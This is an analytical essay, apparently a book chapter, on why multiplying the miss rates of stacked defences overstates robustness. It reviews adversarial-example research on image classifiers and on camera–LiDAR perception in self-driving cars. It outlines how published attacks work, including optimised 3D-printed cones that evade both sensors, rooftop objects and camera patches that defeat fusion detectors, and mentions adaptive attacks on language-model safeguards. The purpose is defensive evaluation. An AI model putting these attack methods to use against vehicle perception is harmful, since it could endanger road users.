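Two years later, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen of them and, using existing techniques, reduced the accuracy of every one to substantially below what its designers had claimed. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without redesigning it for their own. No single attack would have worked against all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive testing. They claim that the tests did not support the designers' claims, not that the ideas behind the defences are worthless. All the designers who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

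Most of this evidence concerns small digital changes to images. An attacker who has to print an object and leave it on a road faces tighter limits, so the overstatement for vehicle layers could be smaller. But experts in attacking neural networks ran these tests and still got them wrong, so a developer who tries a few published stickers on a camera detector has even less reason to trust the resulting 10%.

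When developers multiply the layers' miss rates together, they also multiply the errors in those rates. Suppose a competent attacker could beat each of three layers half the time, but weak tests put each miss rate at 10%. Even if the layers were independent, the attacker would beat all three 12.5% of the time, not 0.1%. An error of a factor of 5 in each layer becomes a factor of 125 in the product. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results illustrate how large the error in a single layer can be. Their best filter cut the success rate of one attack method to 3%, but a different method got past it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort.

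Averaging results over attack methods can also hide misses. If three methods each beat the camera detector in a different 10% of scenes, the average success rate is 10%, but an attacker who picks the right method for each scene succeeds in 30%. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting the best attack for each input. For a stack, the tester must also check that the same attack beats every layer in that scene. Otherwise, separate attacks that each beat only some of the layers could be counted as a joint miss.

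A test shows signs of being broken if a many-step attack does worse than a single-step one, or if an attacker with full knowledge does worse than one without. A larger budget should also bring more success, and an unlimited one should bring complete success. Tramèr and colleagues applied the last check to a defence for speech recognition. The designers' own attack sometimes failed even with no limit on how much noise it could add to the recording, so something had to be wrong with the attack.

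### What an extra layer costs the attacker

Extra layers can still make an attack more expensive. Let cost_i be the least cost of beating layer *i* alone in a given scene, measured in money, effort or the size of the change. Any attack that beats the stack also beats layer *i*, so it costs at least cost_i. That is true of every layer, which gives

cost of beating the stack ≥ the largest cost_i

Beating the whole stack is at least as hard as beating its hardest layer, and may be no harder. If an attack on that layer also works on the others, the others add no protection. He et al. found something close to this for their three image detectors, where beating the combination took only slightly more distortion than beating the strongest one.

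At the other extreme, the feasible sets do not overlap, and no attack within the budget fools both detectors. In between, the attacker may be able to fool both with one object. The painted and dented cone needs 9 units of pattern for the camera detector and 9 units of dent for the LiDAR detector. Doing both takes 18 units if the amounts add, or 12.7 if the total is the straight-line distance from an unmodified cone. When the changes do not interfere with each other, the total need never exceed the sum. Nothing in the argument justifies multiplying the two amounts, and the product of two amounts of money is not an amount of money.

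*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) makes the same point with the internet's thirteen root name servers, which were meant to back each other up. Destroying the buildings, or guessing a separate password for every server, takes about thirteen times the effort of attacking one. If all the servers share a software flaw, attacking the other twelve takes almost no extra effort. If damage to one server can spread to the rest, an attacker needs to damage only one. A car could have this last weakness if its fusion rules let the camera overrule the other sensors.

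In one setting, extra layers come close to multiplying the attacker's difficulty. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, modelled a motor controller with three encrypted channels, where an attacker has to find the keys to two channels to send false commands. The designers choose each key independently at random, and the attacker can only try keys one after another. Finding two keys with certainty takes twice the effort of finding one. But an attacker who can try only 10% of the possible keys has a 10% chance of finding one key and about a 0.5% chance of finding two. That is lower than the 1% given by multiplying the two 10% chances, because the attacker has to split the same number of tries between two keys.

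The result depends on the secrets being independent and the attacker searching without guidance. Neither condition holds for the weaknesses of two neural networks, because networks trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses and gradients guide the attacker. Gashi and colleagues also show that the benefit fades when each layer is weak. The second key raises the effort almost tenfold if the attacker wants a 2% chance of success, but by a factor of only 1.7 to 2 for chances between 50% and 100%.

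### When the attacker chooses the mix

Littlewood and Strigini analysed the case where the layers are independent for any particular attack, using the example of two intrusion detectors on a computer network. Each detector has its own probability of missing each possible attack, and the covariance formula from Littlewood and Miller's model applies, with attacks in place of ordinary inputs.

In security, though, the average depends on who sends the attacks. Suppose the car's developers test its two detectors on a mix of three attack types, and the detectors miss independently within each type. (The numbers are hypothetical.)

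| Attack type | Share of the test | Camera detector misses | LiDAR detector misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 45% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Laser spoofing | 45% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Printed shapes | 10% | 55% | 55% | 30% |
| Whole test | 100% | 10% | 10% | 3% |

The product of the detectors' overall miss rates is 1%, and their joint miss rate in the test is 3%. But an attacker who reads the results, or works them out by trial and error, will use only printed shapes and get past both detectors 30% of the time. The developers measured everything correctly, but the joint rate understates this attacker's success by a factor of ten because they chose the mix of attacks in the test.

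Littlewood and Strigini therefore want testers to report miss rates separately for each type of attack. Together, the two layers cannot miss more attacks of one type than the better layer misses alone, even if their misses within that type are not independent. This limits the combined miss rate to 55% for printed shapes and 0% for stickers and laser spoofing. Littlewood and Strigini also suggest choosing each layer for its strength against the attacks most likely to get past the others. In this example, a third detector that does well on printed shapes would help more than a better sticker detector, even if the third detector had a higher overall miss rate.

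### A case where the product is a valid bound

There is one situation in which multiplying worst-case rates is safe. Suppose the layers are partly random, perhaps because of sensor noise. For a scene *s* and attack *a*, let m_i(*s*, *a*) be the probability that layer *i* misses, and let M_i(*s*) be the highest value that any permitted attack achieves against that layer in that scene. If, once the scene and the attack are given, the layers' outcomes are independent random draws, then

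P(all miss, given *s* and *a*) = m_C × m_L × m_B ≤ M_C × M_L × M_B

The equality is the definition of independence, and the inequality holds because each m_i is at most M_i. The right-hand side does not depend on *a*, so the bound covers every permitted attack, including the best joint attack. If each layer's true worst case in a scene is 10%, no attack gets past all three in that scene more than 0.1% of the time. The bound applies to a single encounter in which the attacker chooses the attack before the noise occurs.

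The developers' 10% figures are usually averages over scenes, however, and the bound need not hold for averages. Suppose that in one scene in ten, each layer has an attack that always beats it, and that in the other nine no attack ever works. Every layer's worst-case rate averages 10%, and the product of the averages is 0.1%. But in the bad scenes the bound is 100%, and a joint attack could reach it, which would make its average success rate 10%. Difficulty varies between scenes here as it does in Eckhardt and Lee's model, but difficult weather comes by chance, whereas an attacker can choose the bend and the hour at which to put the cone on the road. The bound would therefore have to hold in the worst scene the attacker can pick.

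The bound is true for deterministic layers but useless, because each M_i(*s*) is either 0 or 1. If every layer falls to some attack, the product is 1, and a bound of 100% rules nothing out. If one layer withstands all attacks, the product is 0, but the developers don't need to multiply because that layer is enough by itself.

Real vehicle layers fall between these cases because pixel noise, laser timing and the exact angle of approach vary from one drive to the next. A competent attacker optimises over that variation, as with a randomised defence, and looks for a cone that works nearly every time. If each M_i is 95%, the product is 86%. Against the randomly resized images, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier in all ten of ten draws, and still succeeded every time.

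The defences may not fail independently either. A bump in the road tilts the camera and the LiDAR together, and a brake that relies on the detectors' object list has no separate chance to catch their errors.

### A thousand cars and one cone

Suppose the developers do have a true joint miss rate of 0.1% per encounter. An attacker leaves a cone in a lane, and 1,000 cars reach it before anyone takes it away. If the encounters are independent, the probability that at least one car fails to stop is

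1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63

or 63%. The chance passes one half at the 693rd car. With a joint rate of 5.5%, as in the example of rain at dusk, it would do so at the thirteenth.

The encounters may also not be independent. If all the cars run the same deterministic software and approach in almost the same conditions, the cone will defeat nearly all of them or nearly none. The probability of any crash could then be as low as 0.1%, but about a thousand cars would crash if any did. The expected number of crashes is one whether or not the encounters are independent.

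An attacker can also search for a working design on a computer. If 0.1% of the permitted designs beat a deterministic stack, an attacker who has a copy of the software and tries 1,000 random designs has the same 63% chance of finding at least one, without putting anything on a road. Using gradients would normally make the search much shorter. The attacker then prints only a design that worked, so the 0.1% no longer describes the risk to the next car. Littlewood and Strigini recommend looking at the time to the first successful intrusion separately from what follows, because attackers may exploit a known vulnerability intensively until someone fixes it. In a fleet that shares one version of the software, this could continue until every car has the update.

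## Experiments on stacked defences for image classifiers

Most experiments on stacked defences use small image classifiers, because attacks on them take seconds to compute and endanger nobody. Attacking these classifiers is easier than attacking a vehicle on the road, because every defence receives the same digital image and the attacker can control each pixel exactly.

### Three stacks of weak defences

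In 2017, He and colleagues tested whether several defences, each only slightly effective, would be strong when combined. This was apparently the first systematic study of the question. Their attacker had full knowledge of the network and every defence around it. They drew 100 random test images from each of two standard datasets, MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits, 28 pixels square) and CIFAR-10 (photographs), and dropped any that the classifier got wrong before the attack.

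They measured the attacker's cost as distortion, the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values, where each value runs from 0 to 1. Turning one black pixel white costs 1 on this scale, and turning 23 of them white costs 4.8. The search had no distortion limit and simply looked for the smallest change that worked. These are the averages it found:

| Stack | Images | No defence | Strongest part alone | Whole stack |
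|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialist classifiers | MNIST | 1.38 | not given | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not given | 0.18 |

Feature squeezing, designed by Xu, Evans and Qi, simplifies an image in two ways. Reducing the number of brightness levels (the colour depth) removes small changes to many pixels, and replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours removes large changes to a few pixels, so each step should stop what the other lets through. The system classifies the original and both simplified versions, and rejects the image if the results differ too much. Against attackers who did not know about the detector, it was right 99.74% of the time on a mixture of normal and attacked images.

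He and colleagues beat the stack of colour-depth reduction and smoothing on every image. On MNIST, the attacker needed 23% more L2 distortion to beat the stack than to beat colour-depth reduction alone, roughly the difference between flipping 15 pixels and flipping 23. They call both distortions very small, although a person would probably notice 23 flipped pixels in a 784-pixel image. The smoothing step contributed little. Alone, it raised the distortion needed from 1.38 to 1.57 on MNIST and did not raise it on CIFAR-10.

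On CIFAR-10, He et al. needed an average distortion of 0.601 to beat the stack but 0.945 to beat colour-depth reduction alone. They built the images that beat the stack so that the classifier labels them the same way with and without squeezing, which means those images also beat colour-depth reduction. The minimum distortion needed to beat colour-depth reduction alone therefore averages at most 0.601, and the search that returned 0.945 must have missed attacks with less distortion.

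Every figure in the table is an upper limit of this kind. The search against colour-depth reduction left that step out of the gradient, so it could find images that still worked after rounding only by chance. The search against the whole stack also followed the gradient of the smoothed image, which may have led it to more durable changes. He et al. tried another method against colour-depth reduction. On MNIST images with seven bits per pixel, it needed an average distortion of 5.63, about four times the 1.33 that the original method needed, so a developer who knew only the worse method would have overestimated the defence.

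Their second target, by Abbasi and Gagné, consists of 21 digit classifiers. One covers all ten digits. Each digit also has two specialists, one covering only the digits that attacks most often confuse it with and the other covering only the rest. If the classifiers disagree, the system has low confidence in its answer and can reject the image. The design assumes that an attacker cannot fool all of the classifiers at once. He et al. picked a random wrong digit for each image and altered the image so that every classifier covering that digit voted for it. This worked on every image, and the system reported its highest possible confidence in the wrong answer.

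The attacker needed 81% more distortion to fool the stack of specialists than to fool a single classifier. Part of that increase may come from comparing different kinds of attack. The single-classifier baseline of 1.38 matches the figure from the squeezing experiments, where any wrong digit seems to have counted, while the attack on the specialists had to produce a particular wrong digit, which is harder. For the 33 images whose target was a digit often confused with the true one, the average distortion was only 1.86.

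The last stack combined three detectors that separate teams had not designed to be used together, and it rejected an image if any one of them raised an alarm. Gong's team trained a second classifier to tell attacked images from normal ones. Metzen's team trained one to do this from the signals inside the original network, and Feinman's team estimated how typical the signals in the network's last hidden layer were. Distortion rose by about 60%, from 0.11 to 0.18. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a distortion of 0.18 would change each value by less than one of its 255 brightness steps.

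### Attacks that carry over between detectors

He et al. suspected that the three detectors added so little because an attack on one often works on the others. To check, they built attacks against each detector separately and tried them on the other two.

| Attack built against | Fools Gong's detector | Fools Metzen's detector | Fools Feinman's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
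| Metzen's detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Attacks transfer more readily from Gong's detector to Feinman's than the reverse. Feinman's detector misses 96% of the attacks built against Gong's, so it would add little as a second layer behind Gong's. Gong's detector, however, catches 79% of the attacks built against Feinman's and looks like a useful second layer. A developer who ran only one of these tests would get a misleading picture of the pair.

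The attacker chooses which detector to target, and therefore which row of the table applies. At most 18% of the attacks built against Feinman's detector beat all three detectors. Of the attacks built against Metzen's detector, 51% also beat Gong's and 92% also beat Feinman's, so at least 43% must beat all three. An attacker can reach this rate without knowing that the other two detectors exist.

The paper does not explain the asymmetry. Feinman's detector may be the easiest to evade, so an attack on it stops at a small change that the other two still detect. If so, attackers could raise the lower transfer rates by changing each image slightly more than is needed to evade Feinman's detector.

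### Costs are not miss rates

He et al. show that stacking made attacks modestly harder. The multiplication claim predicts a joint miss rate under a fixed limit on distortion, which they did not measure. With no limit on distortion, their search beat the first two stacks on every image, as it had beaten the separate parts of feature squeezing. The feature squeezing result is consistent with the multiplication claim, because success rates of 100% multiply to 100%.

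Suppose the developers limit attacks on CIFAR-10 to a distortion of 0.15. This is between the average distortion needed to beat the bare network (0.11) and the average needed to beat the three detectors (0.18). The stack might stop most attacks at that limit or only a few, depending on how the distortion needed varies between images, which the averages don't show. He et al. would reply that nobody can see a distortion of 0.18, so any sensible limit would allow it. That is a good answer for digital photographs. Their samples were also small, and an attack that succeeds on all of 100 images could still fail on about 3% of images in general.

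Their conclusion that combining weak defences does not make a strong one is well supported. Their claim that stacks are not significantly more resilient than their parts is harder to reconcile with an 81% rise in attack difficulty, even if part of that rise comes from the baseline.

### Larger and more varied stacks

Supporters of stacking can object that two or three layers are too few. *ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020) combined 72 weak defences for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in a hundred categories. Each is a classifier trained on images altered in one way, such as by rotation, shifting or compression. The system takes a vote or averages their outputs.

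Stacking weak defences worked fairly well against attackers who knew only the undefended network. In one CIFAR-100 test, a weak defence picked at random got 52% of the attacked images wrong. Averaging all 22 reduced this to 35%, about a third fewer errors. A network trained to resist attacks got 50% wrong.

Meng and colleagues also tested an attacker with full knowledge of the system, who worked through the weak defences one at a time until enough of them failed. The attacker beat the majority vote on 7.4% of images under a tight limit on distortion and on 71.8% under the loosest limit, fooling 18 of the 22 classifiers on average in the latter case. They point out that each of the strongest attacks took 34 seconds, 170 times as long as an ordinary attack. With all 72 defences on MNIST, it took about ten minutes. That delay would hinder someone attacking thousands of images, but it hardly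 matters to someone who needs only one cone.

They add that a detector caught 89.8% of these attacks on MNIST because the distortion was so heavy. But the attacker had not designed the images to get past the detector, so the attack was not adaptive against that layer. The detector's code came from Feinman, whose method was one of the three that He and colleagues had beaten. The 7.4% figure should also be treated with caution, because the attack took only one gradient step against each classifier to save time, and a longer search might do better.

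*Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression* (Mahfuz, Sahay and El Gamal, 2021) tested two defences in series on CIFAR-10 images. One network removes noise from the image and another compresses the result before classification. The cascade kept 84% accuracy, almost the same as with no attack, against an attack that searches for the smallest successful change and was built against the bare classifier. When the attack was built against the whole cascade, accuracy fell to 9%. Against attacks tailored to each defence alone, accuracy was 7% with the noise remover and 9% with the compressor.

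They also ran an attack with a fixed limit on distortion, which allows a rough test of whether the parts' error rates multiply when stacked. Each part alone got 43% of images wrong, so multiplying would give 18%, but the cascade got 38% wrong. The test is rough because the compressor receives an image that the noise remover has already altered, and because the cascade gets 15% of images wrong with no attack.

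Their own proposal is to choose a defence at random for each image. Attacks tailored to the cascade transferred badly, and a system with only the noise remover still classified 87% of those images correctly. Attacks transferred much more readily between the detectors in the table above. One likely reason for the difference is that the attack on the cascade stops at the smallest change that beats its target, leaving no margin to beat a different defence. When they attacked all five options at once on pictures of clothing, with a fixed limit on the size of the change, accuracy stayed between 71% and 84%. Random choice may therefore help, but an attacker can also average over the options, and the test tried only one simple way of doing so, under one small limit.

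### A defence that passed the standard test

By 2024 designers had a standard tool for checking such claims, an automatic test called AutoAttack that combines four attacks. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and ran it on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, accuracy was lower than the models' designers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

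A 2024 defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere did well on AutoAttack. It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes a prediction from each of several depths of the network, and combines the predictions by a rule that limits the influence of any one overconfident prediction. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, allowing every pixel value to change by up to 8 of 255 steps. The defence classified 62% of CIFAR-10 images and 48% of CIFAR-100 images correctly. An attack designed for the defence reduced these scores to 11% and 14%.

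The attackers used only known techniques. Running an older attack for 500 steps brought the CIFAR-10 figure down to 54%. The defence's combining rule hid the gradient, so they computed the attack on a copy that used a plain average instead. The resulting images lowered the figure on the real defence to 33%. Averaging over the random noise and tuning the search accounted for the rest of the drop. The figures come from tests of the publicly released models on 100 images, with an uncertainty of two or three points. The designers reported slightly higher robustness for larger models that they had not released.

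A simple check would have shown earlier that the original evaluation's attack was too weak. Zhang and colleagues changed the defence so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran that attack on the altered defence. The attack found an adversarial example for only 60% of images.

The first version of Zhang and colleagues' own attack was wrong too. It changed images by up to ten times the allowed amount, because each stage measured its limit from the previous stage's output rather than from the original image. Stanislav Fort, who had helped design the defence, found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program. Developers who measure the miss rate of a vehicle's defence layer could make either mistake, and they could not detect it from the miss rate alone.

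### Training the layers together

The best results for stacking come from adversarial training, in which the developers attack the network throughout its training and teach it to classify the attacked images correctly. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, applied this to pairs of networks whose predictions they averaged, on CIFAR-10 with the same limit of 8 steps per pixel value. After 500 steps of attack on the whole system, accuracy was:

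| System | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Two ordinary networks | 2% |
| One adversarially trained network | 44% |
| One adversarially trained network, about as large as a pair | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained separately | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained as one system | 52% |

The ordinary pair had seemed reasonably accurate under weaker attacks, with 52% accuracy after five steps and 38% after twenty. The pair trained as one system stayed at 52% through all 500 steps. This robustness came with lower accuracy on ordinary images, 87% compared with 95% for an ordinary network.

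Two separately trained networks did no better than one larger network, but training them against attacks that targeted both jointly helped. *CARE* (2024) reports a similar pattern for machine learning in security software, where an adaptive attack easily defeated a simple ensemble but an adversarially trained one resisted.

The gain is still far smaller than multiplying the error rates would give. Grefenstette and colleagues also trained four networks as one system, then attacked each member alone as hard as they could. The members got between 56% and 76% of images wrong. Multiplying the four rates gives 17%, but the strongest attack they found on the whole system made it wrong on 50%. This is better than the best member's 56%, though the members had learned to work as a group and some did badly alone even without an attack. The system also averages its members' outputs, which differs from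 a stack in which one correct layer is enough. The team tried several ways of attacking the whole system and says it can't rule out a stronger one.

### Stacks with a proof attached

Some networks come with a certificate, a mathematical proof that no change within the budget can alter the answer for a given image. This guarantee does not depend on the strength of the attacks used in testing. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) describes a way to stack such networks in a cascade. Each network after the first is trained only on the images that the earlier ones could not certify. In use, the cascade returns the answer of the first network that can certify its answer.

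*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proved that a cascade's certificate can be false even when every member's certificate is true. A cascade can therefore fail even though it seems to satisfy premise 4, that one good layer is enough. Suppose the first network labels an image of a 3 as an 8 but cannot certify that label, so the decision passes to the second network, which certifies a 3. An attacker then changes the image slightly, so that the first network can certify its 8. The second network still answers 3, as its certificate guaranteed, but the first network now decides, so the cascade answers 8.

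One MNIST cascade classified 96% of test images correctly and issued robustness certificates for them, but its accuracy fell to 11% under an attack designed by Mangal and colleagues. The best single network in that cascade had valid certificates for almost 96% of the images, so stacking removed nearly all of the protection. The damage was much smaller on CIFAR-10. In a typical case, the cascade issued certificates for correct answers on 57% of images and was still correct on 50% under attack, while its best single network had valid certificates for 46%.

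Mangal and colleagues write that the cascade is almost always less robust than its best member, but their results support this only for MNIST. The cascade's accuracy under attack fell below the best member's certified accuracy in seven of eight MNIST settings, but stayed above it in all seven CIFAR-10 settings. The CIFAR-10 results do not show that the cascade is better, because its true robustness may be lower than its accuracy under attack, and the best member's may be higher than its certified accuracy.

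Mangal and colleagues offer a sound alternative, a vote that certifies an answer only if the certified votes for it outnumber the certified votes for any rival plus all the uncertified votes. The uncertified votes count against the answer because an attacker might change every one of them. In the paper's example, three networks can each certify 50 of 100 images, and the vote certifies 75. That gain depends on exactly two networks certifying each of the 75 images. If each network certified a random half of the images, the vote would certify only about 50, no more than one network alone. Mangal and colleagues concede that improving on a single network this way is hard with real data.

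### Adaptive testing in 2026

Designers still publish defences that fail against an attacker who knows about them. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) shows this for leading defences that adjust a classifier's outputs, and notes that researchers have hardly studied adaptive attackers who can only query the system. Safeguards for language models have also failed repeatedly once attackers optimised against the deployed version. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore tested their safeguards against an attacker who knew the defence, and identified the one safeguard they lacked the resources to test this way.

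Adversarial training and certificates have held up best under such tests, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes limits to both. Adversarial training becomes impractical for large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and does not protect against kinds of change not included in training. The most common certificates for large networks require heavy computation and typically cover only changes too small to see, which are far smaller than a sticker on a van or a dent in a traffic cone.

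## One object against camera and LiDAR together

The image classifiers in those experiments received a single digital picture, but a car has sensors that work on different physical principles. In 2021, Cao and colleagues showed that a single object can mislead a camera and a LiDAR together in the systems they attacked. Many designers believe that an attacker cannot defeat two such sensors at once, because they assume that no single object can mislead both and that a car will notice an obstacle as long as one sensor still delivers good data. Whether the second assumption holds depends on how the car fuses its data.

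### Fusion by rules and fusion inside a network

Rule-based fusion merges the two detectors' finished lists of objects. If the rule keeps every object that appears on either list, an attacker has to remove the cone from both. Premise 4, that one layer is enough to stop the attack, then holds for the two detectors by construction. It fails if the rule keeps only the objects on both lists, because the attacker then has to defeat only one detector. Under that rule, two detectors that each miss 10% of cones independently would together miss 19%.

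In network fusion, a neural network combines intermediate features from both sensors and produces one list of detected objects. Guesmi and Shafique note that network fusion is often more accurate, while rule-based fusion makes it easier to swap one detector for another.

Combining evidence from two sensors can help a network find faint objects, but it can also let an attack on one sensor hide an object that the other detects clearly. Suppose, as a simplification, that the network adds the evidence from the two sensors and reports an object if the total is above 1. A faint cone that contributes 0.7 from each sensor scores 1.4, so the network finds it, although neither sensor's evidence would be enough alone. A clear cone might contribute 2 from the LiDAR and 1 from the camera. An attacker who can only put stickers on it cannot change the LiDAR's 2, but may be able to push the camera's contribution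 down to −1.5. The total falls to 0.5 and the network misses the cone. Under the rule that either sensor is enough, the cone would still have been detected because the LiDAR's 2 is above 1.

Real networks combine features in more complicated ways, but their LiDAR branch also produces no separate detection that would survive a corrupted camera branch. Developers can measure a LiDAR-only detector and find that it misses 10% of attacks, but that figure doesn't describe any layer in the car.

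### How a change of shape reaches both sensors

Cao and colleagues changed the object's shape because this could mislead both the camera and the LiDAR. A laser pulse returns from wherever it strikes a surface, so a dent moves points in the point cloud. The same dent changes the object's outline and shading in a camera image. They left the colour alone because repainting would make the object more conspicuous and printers reproduce exact colours badly.

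The attacker begins with recordings of the target road. A program inserts a 3D model of the object into both the image and the point cloud, with the same geometry and position in each, and runs the two networks on the result. The loss is the sum of the networks' confidence in the object, plus a penalty that keeps the surface smooth enough to print. The search lowers this loss by moving the corner points of the model's surface, keeping every coordinate within 2 cm of its original value. It averages the loss over random rotations and shifts of the object so that the design still works as the car approaches.

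The main technical obstacle was the LiDAR processing. Many LiDAR networks first divide space into cells and compute features such as the number of points in each. Because a point is either inside a cell or outside it, this step gives no useful gradient, so the team replaced it with a smooth function that closely approximates it. Of the settings they varied, the steepness of that function affected the attack's success most.

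They counted an attack as successful only if the camera network and the LiDAR network both missed the object, in which case no rule for merging the two lists of detections could restore it. Some merging rules would be easier to defeat, so the reported figure is a lower limit on the attack's success rate against any particular rule. It is also the joint miss rate of a two-layer stack under a joint attack.

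### Results against four pairs of networks

Cao and colleagues took their targets from two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware.AI, an earlier generation of Autoware. Both systems use rules to combine camera and LiDAR results. The researchers combined two LiDAR networks with two camera networks and attacked each pair in 100 scenes from KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives. They used only scenes where the system detected the ordinary object and placed the object 7 metres ahead, the braking distance they assume at 25 mph.

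| LiDAR network | Camera network | Small object | Both miss it | Both miss the toy car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 5.5 | Apollo 5.5 | Traffic cone | 100% | 91% |
| Apollo 5.5 | YOLO v3 | Bench | 100% | 93% |
| Apollo 2.5 | Apollo 5.5 | Traffic cone | 100% | 96% |
| Apollo 2.5 | YOLO v3 | Bench | 100% | 97% |

The toy car, big enough for a child to sit in, was the hardest object to hide, probably because the networks had seen so many cars in training. Even these figures may understate what an attacker could do, because the search minimised the sum of the two networks' scores, so it could settle on a shape that one of them still detected. The search moved the toy car's points by 3.3 to 3.5 cm on average, close to the maximum of about 3.5 cm allowed by the 2 cm limit on each coordinate.

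Smaller changes to the cone still worked. With changes limited to 1 cm, 93% of the cones got past both Apollo 5.5 networks, and 76% did with a limit of half a centimetre. The 105 people surveyed generally found the altered cone as innocent as the original and less suspicious than some ordinary broken cones.

Random changes of a similar average size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, compared with 100% for the optimised shape. These results show the gap between the average input and the worst one on a pair of vehicle detectors. A genetic algorithm, which breeds better shapes without using gradients, reached 9% after 2,000 candidates per scene, twice as many as the gradient search needed. Developers who tested their stack with the genetic algorithm would have measured a joint miss rate close to the 10% that the running example assumes for a single layer, when the optimised shape's rate was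 about eleven times what they measured.

The results do not show whether the two networks' misses are correlated under attack, because Cao and colleagues did not report each network's miss rate separately. Both networks missed the toy car together in at least 91% of attacks, so each network's own miss rate was at least 91%, and the product of the two rates was at least 83%. The results undermine the multiplication claim because both rates are so high. Developers who multiply 10% by 10% expect one attack in 100 to get past both detectors, but here at least 91 in 100 did.

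### Tests with printed objects and a simulated car

Rendering an object into a recording is easier than building it. Cao and colleagues had three ways to check whether their results would hold on a road.

The only full-scale test covered the LiDAR alone. The researchers printed a distorted cube 75 cm across and drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR around it. The older Apollo network detected an ordinary box of that size in 84 of 99 frames and the distorted cube in 1 of 108.

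They then lost access to the car, so they tested both sensors on a miniature road in the laboratory. The cone was less than a sixth of its normal size. A phone served as the camera, and a small LiDAR supplied the points, which the team scaled up to road dimensions. At 20 random positions, the two Apollo 5.5 networks together found an ordinary cone 19 times and missed the altered one 18 times. With so few positions, the attack's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 99%. All the positions corresponded to a cone 3 to 3.5 metres ahead, where the ordinary cone was easiest to detect. That makes the test fair to the detectors, but a car at 25 mph could no longer stop in that distance. The evidence for greater distances comes from digital tests, in which the cone evaded both networks in over 95% of cases at distances between 5 and 35 metres, or about 80% when the search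 did not average over rotations and shifts.

In a driving simulator, Apollo drove towards the altered cone at 30 km/h and hit it in all 100 runs. It stopped for the ordinary cone every time. Both networks missed the altered cone in every frame of the approach, so Apollo had no detection to brake for. The 100 runs used one cone on one road with small variations in timing and path, so they show that the attack is reliable in that setting but provide little evidence about other roads.

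The attacker in these experiments knew both networks completely. Attacks built on one pair of networks worked against other pairs about 75% of the time, which suggests that less knowledge might be enough. But two LiDAR and two camera networks give only four pairs, and each pair shares a network with two of the other three. In two thirds of the transfers, the attacker had therefore already optimised against one of the target's two networks. The transfer test on the miniature road also reused a network, with 17 of 20 positions working against an older LiDAR network paired with the same camera network. The rate could be much lower against a car whose networks are all unfamiliar.

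The newer Apollo version was current when Cao and colleagues wrote, but detectors have changed a great deal since. The team did not test radar or network fusion, or drive a full-sized car with both sensors towards a full-sized cone.

### An object on the roof of another car

Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, attacked a detector that fuses camera and LiDAR data inside the network. Their attacker puts an object on a car's roof so that other vehicles fail to detect the car. They adjusted the object's shape and colours while keeping it within a box about 1.6 metres wide and 1 metre high. The same object had to work on every car in a dataset, whereas Cao and colleagues prepared theirs for a particular road.

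The table gives the share of previously detected cars that disappeared, on KITTI and on Xenith, a larger private dataset.

| Detector | Sensor that the attack targeted | KITTI | Xenith |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | LiDAR | 31.9% | 23.8% |
| Fusion | None (random object) | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Fusion | LiDAR | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Fusion | Camera | 26.1% | 42.8% |
| Fusion | Both | 32.8% | 43.2% |

Adding a camera cut the success rate of attacks on the LiDAR from 32% to 8% on KITTI. But it also let attackers target the camera, and on Xenith the fusion detector lost 43% of the cars, compared with 24% for the LiDAR-only detector. A stack that accepts a detection from either detector cannot miss more cars than its LiDAR detector alone. The fusion network did, unless the search for attacks on the LiDAR-only detector happened to be much weaker. Attacking both sensors instead of the camera alone gained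 almost nothing on Xenith but raised the success rate from 26% to 33% on KITTI. Attacking the LiDAR alone was much less successful on both datasets, which suggests that the attacks worked mainly by corrupting the image features.

These rates are far below 91%. One object had to work on tens of thousands of cars, and the large vehicle beneath it still reflected the laser normally. The attack also transferred poorly between datasets. An object optimised on KITTI hid 14% of the cars in Xenith, and one optimised on Xenith hid 13% of the cars in KITTI. Both rates were only two to three times that of a random object. *SABER* (2025), an attack on camera-only detectors, criticises such rooftop objects as invasive because the attacker has to alter the vehicle he wants to hide. That requirement limits who could use the attack, though it does not apply to a cone left in a lane.

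### Defeating fusion through the camera alone

If attacks on the camera do most of the damage, an attacker might leave the LiDAR data untouched. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, tried this on six camera-LiDAR detectors with printed patches, which are much cheaper than 3D-printed objects. All six detectors combine the sensors inside the network or feed one sensor's features into the other's input. The team spent about twelve hours on one graphics processor searching for the parts of the image where a change did the most harm, then about three hours optimising a patch.

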